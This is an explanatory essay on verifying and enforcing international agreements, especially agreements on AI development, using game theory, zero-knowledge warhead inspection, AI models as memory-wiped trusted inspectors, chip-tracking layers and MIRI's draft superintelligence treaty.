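# Using AI and Brain Emulation to Monitor and Enforce Global Agreements

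## Why international agreements break down and what enforcement must supply

Several writers on the long-term future have proposed that advanced artificial intelligence, or software copies of human minds, could police agreements between states by watching for violations, carrying out inspections, or stopping forbidden acts before they happen. These proposals address an old weakness of international agreements, which is that no court or police force can compel governments to comply. An agreement that would leave every government better off can still collapse, because each government does best if it cheats while the others comply, and each knows that the others can reason the same way. Political scientists call this a collective action problem.

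Arms races are the usual example. Two rivals may spend money arming against each other and end up with the same balance of power they started with. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and ask why states so seldom negotiate to keep the same balance without that spending.

A race to build advanced AI would have the same structure with higher stakes. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that an accident with a powerful AI system could harm all of humanity, while the benefits of building it first would go mostly to the winner. Each competitor therefore has a reason to sacrifice more safety for speed than it would like its rivals to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, propose that states halt dangerous advances until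 development can go on safely (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the fact that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which would also make cheating on any such treaty attractive.

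### Terms and targets

Verification means finding out what a party to an agreement did, then deciding whether that breaks a rule. American officials collect intelligence on a suspicious activity, list the treaty obligations that might apply, and assess the intelligence against them, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Even very good inspectors can fail at the second step. For example, the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban making plutonium and similar material for nuclear weapons after a set date, so an inspector who finds plutonium would still have to work out when it was made and for what purpose.

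Enforcement means making violation unprofitable or impossible through penalties, interception, or constraints built into equipment. Behavioural control means shaping or blocking what people or AI agents do, rather than only observing it. For example, a chip that blocks forbidden computations is a form of behavioural control, while a seismic station that registers a nuclear test is a verification tool.

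Two of the technologies in these proposals are still largely hypothetical in the form described. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do; *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) adds that it should be able to handle unfamiliar domains. A brain emulation, which no one has yet made, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would.

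The last term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stays out of sight and enforces a few background rules. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads until its followers can make everyone else comply. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, which arise because no one has authority over the parties. Today, a badly run state loses ground to its neighbours, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. But a singleton would remove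 these safeguards, because no independent state would remain outside it.

An enforcement system can target states, individuals or AI agents. Treaties bind states, but governments no longer hold all the relevant power. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) say the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write regulations. Individuals matter because a few people with the right technology might do what once took an army, which is the worry behind Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis". AI agents are programs that pursue tasks over many steps with little supervision. They matter because governments and companies can assign them work that a treaty forbids.

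How an actor can be restrained depends on whether it is a state, a terrorist or an AI agent. Penalties can deter a state because it has trade, territory and allies to lose. A terrorist who expects to die in the attack has nothing to lose, so only interception will work. Developers can build restraints into an AI agent in advance, but a government that trains its own agents can leave them out.

### When cheating pays

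Take a single decision first. A government gains $G$ if it cheats. Inspectors detect the cheating with probability $p$, and detection costs the government $L$. It complies if

$$G \le pL.$$

If cheating is worth 10 and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, the penalty must be at least 50 to deter it. Better surveillance raises the chance of detection, $p$, and harsher sanctions raise the penalty, $L$. If either is zero, raising the other does not deter cheating.

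Most agreements run for years, though, and often the penalty is the collapse of the agreement itself. Suppose that a government receives $R$ in every period in which both sides comply and $P$ in every period in which both violate. While it cheats and the other side goes on complying, it receives $T$, the temptation. The ordering is $T > R > P$. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now, and suppose that the other side needs $k$ periods to detect the cheating, after which both sides violate for good. Compliance forever is worth $R/(1-d)$. Cheating is worth $T$ for $k$ periods and $P$ from then on, so the government complies if

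$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T\,\frac{1-d^k}{1-d} + P\,\frac{d^k}{1-d}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-d$ and collecting the terms in $d^k$ gives

$$d^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The right-hand side compares what the cheat gains over honest compliance with what it stands to lose when the agreement collapses. The left-hand side shrinks as detection gets slower, because the cheat gives less weight to later punishment.

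Let $R=3$, $P=1$ and $d=0.9$ a year. If cheating yields $T=5$, the ratio is $2/4$, and $0.9^k$ stays above one half for about 6.6 years, so inspectors have that long to detect it. If cheating yields $T=20$, the ratio is $17/19$ and they have about 1.06 years. At $T=100$ they have ten weeks, and at $T=1000$ a week. When the gain from cheating is large, the permitted delay is roughly inversely proportional to it, so an inspectorate that is fast enough for tanks may be far too slow for a technology that transforms the balance of power. Impatience also shortens the permitted delay. A ruler who fears losing office and values next year only half as much as this one ($d=0.5$) will cheat at $T=5$ unless detection comes within one year.

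These figures make real treaties look better than they are in some respects. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that the victim always carries out its threat to abandon the agreement, even though it also loses $R-P$ a year by doing so. If inspectors did raise false alarms, abandoning the agreement at the first alarm would sooner or later destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

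### Detection that comes too late or leads to nothing

The repeated-game condition assumes that the cheat can still be penalised after detection. A response arrives in time only if $k + r < m$, where $k$ is the number of months it takes to detect the violation, $r$ is the number the other side then needs to organise a response, and $m$ is the number before the violation becomes decisive. If $r$ is at least as large as $m$, the response will be too late even when detection is immediate.

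Shulman and Armstrong think that AI could produce this situation. They are concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and technological progress speeds up sharply. A rival a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely, even of nuclear weapons. They note that there is time to punish a state after it violates a nuclear treaty, but they expect that a state which secretly carried out an intelligence explosion could withstand later sanctions. Whether progress would be so abrupt is disputed, but if it were, enforcement would have to act before the violation succeeded, which is why the proposals move from verification towards behavioural control.

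One result of Coe and Vaynman's seems to contradict this point about deterrence, but it depends on one side paying the other to comply. In their model, if inspection reveals no military secrets, two sides can always strike a deal, even when one could arm swiftly and decisively and the other could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, a cheat gains nothing over having no agreement, because the other side sees the arming at once and responds exactly as it would have anyway. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding, and they can share the saving. Where arming would bring near-total victory, however, the payment to the potential violator would be close to everything it could have taken, and the weaker party might call that bargain extortion.

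Detection does little to deter cheating without a penalty. If a cheat keeps receiving $T$ after everyone knows, it will cheat whatever the value of $k$, because $T$ forever is better than $R$ forever. If it only has to stop cheating and goes back to receiving $R$, then $R$ replaces $P$ in the condition, the ratio becomes 1, and only instant detection deters it.

History gives some support to the pessimists. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, holds that Washington is typically reluctant to act on its opponents' non-compliance because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Evidence of a violation can also be too uncertain to justify abandoning a treaty. In September 1991, according to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States judged that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that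 abolished a class of missiles. Coe and Vaynman also cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on states that hesitate to disclose a violation because doing so would reveal how they found it.

The record is less bleak than the think tank's account suggests. One example is the Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty on missile defences, which Ford raises in Wellen and Ford's *An Exchange on Arms Control Verification*. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, Washington complained for years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Pressure worked, but it took six years. By the arithmetic above, enforcement that slow is tolerable when a violator stands to gain only a little, but hopeless when the gain is large.

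### The transparency-security trade-off

States mostly do not welcome inspectors, even if better detection would make compliance easier to secure. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an attacker. For example, an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the base is, how well guarded it is and what else is in the hangars.

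Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost $c$ for a secret programme that succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watcher still notices the attempt with probability $\tau$. Let $S$ be the total saving from a deal, $W$ the arming state's prospects once it has the new weapons, and $V$ what it gets if the deal collapses. When the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible if and only if

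$$d\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge d\lambda\,(W - V) - c.$$

This is a more detailed version of the one-shot condition. The bracket is the probability that cheating is detected, either because the new weapons appear or because the monitor catches the programme early, and $S$ is the most the cheater can lose. The right-hand side is the net temptation to cheat. Solving for $\tau$ gives the minimum level of monitoring, which rises with the programme's speed and military value.

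Inviting inspectors in raises $\tau$, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. Past some point, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the deal. Inspection therefore has a maximum workable level as well as a minimum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both governments, and they arm. People easily overlook that the inspected state may be willing to comply with the agreement and still refuse inspection, because it cannot trust the government that employs the inspectors.

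Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The inspections therefore failed to dispel doubts about Iraq's weapons, and those doubts contributed to the invasion of 2003. Saddam also wanted Iran to stay unsure about his arsenal, so fear of the United States may not fully explain the obstruction.

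Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The superpowers' Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that satellites could see. *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes 2021) recounts that the two sides even opened the roofs of their missile silos when a satellite passed overhead. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but this does not show that the trade-off caused 40% of the world's arming. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always claim that it needs secrecy.

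AI affects both the floor and the ceiling. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) separates three effects of a new monitoring technology:

- how much a state can see without its rival's consent;
- whether it can prove to the rival that it collects only what the two agreed;
- how much the technology helps a violator to hide.

AI helps on the first count, because software can search satellite images for mobile missiles, or seismic records for small nuclear tests, at a scale that human analysts cannot match. It does badly on the second, because an inspected state cannot tell what a rival's software might extract from scraps of data that once seemed harmless, and the rival cannot offer reassurance by revealing its algorithms without exposing its own secrets. The article leaves the question of hiding open, since AI can also fabricate images and fool other AI.

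Some of the article's technical examples are dated, but the worry about proof does not depend on AI being weak. The better the software gets at inference, the more an inspected state has to fear from letting it see anything. An AI inspector would reduce the work of inspection, but that was never the main obstacle for agreements that need access to secret sites. The inspector would have to come with a guarantee, convincing to a hostile government, about what happens to any information it sees that is unrelated to the agreement.

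### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban similar things but differ sharply in verification. The biological convention entered into force in 1975 without an inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but the scale of the programme emerged only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, seventeen years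 after the convention entered into force. That is more than twice the longest detection delay that would still deter even the modest temptation of $T=5$.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a standing inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. A member may also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The negotiators balanced verification against secrecy by allowing the inspected state to cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

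Inspection did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later held its air force responsible for further chemical attacks. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, which is a very small $L$ for a government fighting for survival.

Inspections may not explain all of the difference between the two conventions. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and the major powers had little military use for poison gas. Biology is also harder to inspect, since a vat that grows vaccine can grow anthrax. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the biological convention, arguing in part that inspections would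 put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Even so, *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* cites both conventions as evidence that such regimes matter even when parties violate them.

AI looks more like biology than chemistry in this respect. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised plants, but Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They concluded that checking compliance would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines across whole countries. Sotala and Yampolskiy are a little more hopeful. They argue that frontier research tends to need large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect.

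### Where the idea came from

The idea of using machines to monitor and enforce agreements grew out of a small literature on the far future. Bostrom's note on the singleton, published in a journal in 2006, named better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI among the technologies that might make one possible. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how far the experience with nuclear weapons applies to software that can think. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his argument, AI might itself make controlling AI feasible, because early systems could search data from mass surveillance and wiretaps for signs that someone was building a more advanced one. Shulman's later paper on brain emulations added the idea of machine inspectors that could report only treaty violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey first came out as a technical report in 2013, grouped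 these suggestions under international mass surveillance, alongside a proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would hold back more dangerous AI. They expected heavy political resistance, and they passed on a warning from the philosopher Mark Walker that people would sabotage a system that invaded their privacy too far. They also reported the objection that nobody has drawn a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so an inspector with access to every computer on Earth might still not know what to report.

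## Inspectors that report only violations

Selective disclosure is a proposed way for a state to prove compliance without exposing its other secrets. The inspector sees everything but can report only whether anyone has broken a rule. Human inspectors cannot credibly promise to reveal nothing else, because they remember what they see and their governments will ask about it when they return. Software might meet this requirement, because its owners can limit its output and erase its stored data.

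### How an inspection would run

Suppose that two states have agreed not to train AI models on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Each wants proof that the other complies, and neither will hand over its training data. An inspection could run as follows:

1. Both governments approve the inspector. They examine its software and hardware and agree on the test it will apply.
2. The inspected state loads its training data, its code and the finished model into the machine.
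3. The software searches the data for forbidden sequences and checks that this data really produced this model.
4. It outputs a single word, "compliant" or "violation", at a time that both sides fixed in advance.
5. The two governments erase the machine's memory together.

Agreeing on the test is hard. If the inspected state can read the test in detail, it can doctor its data to pass. If it can't, it has to worry that the test is collecting other information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests keeping the test hidden but limiting what it can do. The output would be too short to carry much beyond the test's result. The approved program could also let the test run a model without reading its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

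If the inspected state disputes a verdict after the inspector's memory has been erased, nobody can check the verdict unless that state has kept a sealed copy of whatever it submitted. A second inspector could then repeat the test on the same material.

### What a yes or no gives away

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. After $n$ such answers there are at most $2^n$ possible sequences, so the recipient can sort the possible secrets into at most $2^n$ groups. Let $X$ be the secret and $A$ the sequence of answers. Then

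$$I(X;A) \le H(A) \le \log_2 2^n = n,$$

where $I(X;A)$ is the average number of bits that the answers reveal about the secret, and $H(A)$ is the recipient's uncertainty about the answers before they arrive. The bound holds even if the recipient chooses each question in the light of earlier answers.

Honest inspections would usually reveal far less than the maximum. If the recipient expects a "violation" verdict one time in a hundred, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a year of daily answers carries under 30 bits rather than 365. A saboteur who had tampered with the software could leak more by making it raise alarms in a pattern that encodes a secret, though a run of false alarms would be conspicuous. The timing of answers can leak information more subtly. An answer that may arrive at any of 1,024 moments can carry ten extra bits, so both sides should fix the moment beforehand.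 Staying silent when there is no violation does not reduce what is revealed, because the recipient can then read silence as "compliant".

A few bits reveal more of a short secret than of a long one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion bits, so a thief who received one yes-or-no answer a day would need about 22 billion years to copy it. But suppose a state hides a mobile missile in one of 1,024 shelters. Its rival can ask whether the missile is in the northern half of the shelters, keep halving the remaining group, and find the missile in ten questions. In general, $n$ yes-or-no answers can multiply a rival's chance of guessing a secret correctly by as much as $2^n$, so ten answers can turn one chance in 1,024 into certainty. A limit on the length of each answer therefore protects AI models much better than it protects missiles. For short secrets,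 the parties also have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

Selective disclosure is one form of what privacy researchers call structured transparency, which aims to let someone learn the answer to an agreed question while everything else stays hidden. A designer has to protect the inputs, limit what the answer reveals, prove that the inputs are genuine and that the machine ran the agreed computation, and settle who may change the arrangement. Counting bits helps only with limiting what the answer reveals. If the inspected state supplies false data, the answer may be useless even if it reveals nothing more than agreed.

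### The precedent of nuclear warheads

A treaty that limited warheads, rather than the missiles that carry them, would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. No nuclear power will let a foreign inspector see the design, so engineers have tried to build "information barriers", electronic systems that measure the object and display only whether it is a real warhead. But the host might rig the electronics, or the inspector might use them to collect secret information. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that a barrier both sides can trust has proved difficult to build.

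*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes an inspection that does not measure the secret. The inspection adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a simple example, a host has two cups and claims that each holds the same number of marbles, $X$, which she wants to keep secret. She privately fills two bags with $N-X$ marbles each, where $N$ is a number that both sides know. The inspector decides which bag goes with which cup, the host combines each pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If the host is honest, both totals are $N$, so the inspector learns nothing about $X$. If the cups differ, the host can prepare a different bag to match each one, but the inspector will pair them wrongly half the time. Her chance of going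 undetected falls to about 3% after five rounds.

For warheads, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. The host privately takes a neutron image of a genuine warhead and loads the detectors with its negative, so that places where the warhead blocks many neutrons start with many bubbles. The inspector then chooses which loaded detectors to place behind which object. If the object matches the genuine warhead, its image and the negative add up to the same bubble count, $N_{max}$, everywhere, apart from random noise. The inspector could have generated such noise herself, so she learns nothing about the warhead from it.

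The 2014 results came from calculations. In slides under the same title, Glaser and Goldston (2015) show a simulated cheat that removes 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from a ring in the test object. The missing piece is visible in the image. They also simulate using lower-energy neutrons on a plutonium ball 8 centimetres across to detect a switch from weapons-grade plutonium to a less pure mix.

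Philippe and colleagues then tried the method on real objects, though not on nuclear ones. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood, fired 14-MeV neutrons at them from one direction, and counted bubbles in a row of seven detectors. They ran each scenario ten times and added the counts, for an $N_{max}$ of 1,191. Their test statistic was

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{(N_i-N_{max})^2}{2N_{max}+N_{ref,i}},$$

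where $N_i$ is the total in detector $i$ and $N_{ref,i}$ is the count behind the reference object alone. The denominator is the variance they expected from noise, so a genuine object should give a $T$ of about 7.

| Object under the hood | $T$ | Chance of so large a $T$ from a genuine object |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.35 | below $10^{-16}$ |
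| One steel cube added or removed | 132.72 and 87.80 | $3\times10^{-16}$ or less |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The genuine object passed and revealed no visible pattern. Three of the fakes clearly failed. The fake with one steel cube replaced by aluminium was harder to detect, and an inspector who tolerated only one false alarm in a hundred would have let it pass. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated testing for differences this small.

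They also work out how a clever host would cheat. With $n$ objects, including the genuine reference, the host should present $n-1$ fakes and prepare matching detectors for all of them. The fraud succeeds outright if the inspector happens to give the only honest detector set to the reference, which has probability $1/n$. Otherwise a mismatched object slips through with probability at most $\beta$. The total is at most

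$$\frac{1}{n}+\beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

or 19% for ten objects and $\beta=0.1$. More rounds reduce it further.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal and found the analogy with cryptography weaker than it looked. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the test shows only that objects match one another, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead that she already trusts, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and must keep track of it between inspections. Failed tests are a worse problem, because any result other than a flat one exposes part of the host's negative. If somebody forgot to switch on the neutron source, the inspector would see the whole negative. Small misalignments can also leak a little information each time,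 which can add up over many inspections even when every result looks clean.

Marleau and colleagues suggest tipping the detectors into a box before counting, which removes the spatial pattern. Glaser and Goldston would let the host check the results for leaks before the inspector reads them, after both sides have sealed photographs of the detectors so that the host cannot alter anything. But each fix adds steps that the other side has to trust. Marleau and colleagues also note that a host might occasionally fail a test on purpose to keep its neighbours guessing about its arsenal.

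Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to treaty records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working prototype for tracking warheads, in which a state commits to encrypted records and later proves that they satisfy the treaty without revealing their contents. The prototype has run only in simulation, and the paper leaves extending it to several signatories for future work.

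### An AI model as the trusted go-between

Matching objects and checking records are narrow tasks, but an inspector has to understand a laboratory's files to judge whether they describe a forbidden weapons project. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but running a language model this way takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word), according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

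*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. Its simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, the exact prompt, the form of the input (two whole numbers), and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". The same arrangement would let a regulator check how a company stores customers' data. The model would read the company's code and database, and could answer only YES or NO to a question that both sides had approved.

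Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes that the users can verify, and the model must be competent and trustworthy enough for the task. They imagine a chip with a publicly known model built into it. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory.

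An AI inspector is in one respect weaker than the warhead protocol. In that protocol, the loaded detectors hold the secret as a negative, but a matching warhead cancels it out and leaves only a flat count. An AI inspector reads the secret in full, and the parties rely on its hardware to contain the secret until they erase the memory. The guarantee is also weaker than a cryptographic one. Shumailov and colleagues concede that nobody can prove such a system mathematically correct, because ordinary language does not specify an exact function for the model to compute.

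In their own small experiment, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand random graphs and asked whether a proposed colouring obeyed a simple rule. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. If a correct colouring had represented compliance, the model would have wrongly accused 86% of the honest parties. Newer models are much better, so the figures are a poor guide to what is possible now, but they illustrate why the parties would have to measure an inspector's error rate on the actual task before relying on it.

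Even a low error rate causes trouble when violations are rare. Suppose that one inspection in a thousand concerns a real violation, that the inspector catches 90% of violations, and that it falsely accuses 1% of compliant parties. Only about one accusation in twelve would be true:

$$\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.01}\approx 8\%.$$

A human inspector who raised an alarm could show what she had found, but a one-word verdict gives the other side no way to tell a true accusation from a false one. An alarm should therefore lead to another inspection rather than a penalty. The inspected state would then have to reveal more or refuse, and other states might treat a refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues say already happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

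Duddu and He describe the first implementation of the idea. They run a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. They found that the model can still reveal secrets in its answers, so they train it to resist questions meant to extract them, and a separate monitor rewrites any answer that still leaks. In three applications, including questions about a confidential document, they report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. These answers were free text, which is harder to check for leaks than the yes or no a treaty inspector would give. The inspector would therefore need less protection at the output, but it would face attacks from states rather than the academic attacks used in these tests.

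People have begun to use this software outside the laboratory. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Everyone involved wanted the pilot to succeed, so it shows that the software works but not that the software would withstand a hostile government.

### Watching the development of AI

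Monitoring an agreement to limit AI would be an obvious use for such inspectors, because the same data centre holds both the evidence and the secrets. Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of what to watch. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with specialists, and considered only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Checking smaller activity would need more precise methods and extend to ordinary people's computers.

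A verifier would have to establish that a state did what it declared, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A violator will cheat on whichever of these is easiest to fake. If the verifier would catch cheating on each of the first three with 95% probability but would find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, it has a 30% chance of detecting a well-planned violation.

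Baker and colleagues identify six "layers", each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own.

| Layer | What it would watch | State of readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic versions common but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
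| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to set up, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Precedents exist, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted signals, cyber operations | In use, but hard for other states to check |

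In some checks, a state declares how it trained a model, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of the training on trusted computers to see whether the results match. If 5% of the segments were declared falsely, checking 60 of them will expose the cheating about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were, the same number of checks will expose it about 6% of the time. Power meters have a similar limit, because they can't distinguish a small amount of forbidden computing from measurement error. These methods therefore suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of cheating.

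The layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. But a government that planned to cheat would choose a small and loyal team, and with 20 people the chance falls to 18%. That chance will fall further as AI takes over engineers' work, although Baker and colleagues expect that people will still have to build and run the data centres.

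The technical layers are further from ready. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but they judge that until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get past the devices on and around the chips. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one of the leading designs, and Baker and colleagues expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. At that level of spending, governments that suddenly wanted an agreement could rely on little besides whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

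An AI inspector could improve how these layers handle confidential information. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. Fixed software is predictable, but its developers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up a suspicious result, but they remember the confidential information they see. Baker and colleagues cite a suggestion from Ben Harack and others to physically isolate volunteer auditors so that little information can get out. An AI auditor could investigate as flexibly as a person and have its memory wiped afterwards. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this.

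### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an example of a much stricter agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, would forbid states from developing artificial superintelligence and require them to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Its drafters say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

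Their threshold for oversight is far below the one Baker and colleagues use. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. The drafters want to make unmonitored training too slow to be worthwhile. A run that takes three months on 10,000 H100s would take about 156 years on 16. They also want to avoid monitoring private individuals, very few of whom own that much hardware. But the methods above are worst at detecting activity on this scale. Inspectors could perhaps compensate at known clusters by watching every chip, but they would also have to search for hidden clusters small enough to fit in a single room.

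The treaty would also restrict research. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have a division for research controls, alongside those for tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's head could immediately change which research is forbidden or what size of cluster is monitored. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. The drafters want this flexibility because a new method might need far fewer chips. But research is harder to inspect than hardware, and Baker and colleagues chose to count computing power partly because algorithms take up so little physical space. Meters on chips would not detect a researcher working out a better training method on paper, so this part of the treaty would depend heavily on interviews, informants and surveillance of scientists.

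A majority of the fifteen council members could order a challenge inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, which avoids the problem that undermined complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are formally easier to start, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. No member of that convention has ever requested one, so the difficulty of getting approval may not be what deters states.

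Parties to the treaty would promise to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in non-member states, and they would deny those states advanced AI chips. The treaty also provides for "protective actions", with a dispute process to minimize unnecessary actions. The drafters reason that a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Baker and colleagues, writing about AI agreements in general, list possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions and export controls to cyber and military attacks.

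A one-word verdict may be enough to reassure a rival every month that nothing is wrong, but no government should bomb a data centre because a sealed machine has output the word "violation". Its allies would certainly ask to see the evidence. A workable treaty would have to specify what the inspected state must disclose after an alarm, and to whom, before anyone acts on it.

### Sites that nobody declares

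Full access to a list of sites does not help inspectors find a violation somewhere else. Glaser and Goldston acknowledge this problem for warheads. Their protocol can authenticate the items a state presents, but it cannot show that the state has no others. They call that question very important but set it aside.

AI chips are easier to track than warheads in one way, because only a small number of factories make them. Baker and colleagues suggest recording who owns each chip and where it is, from manufacture to destruction, and checking random samples. Chips bought before any agreement would be harder to account for, because inspectors would have to trace them afterwards. Inspectors can use satellites to look for large data centres, but not those underground or under water, and developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites.

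These weak methods can support one another. A state that builds a data centre under water to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that can do this, and an employee might reveal it. Chips could also be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But this would go beyond verifying compliance to controlling behaviour, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers.

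### Rules too vague to check

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft regulates measurable things, such as chips and the number of operations in a training run, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers.

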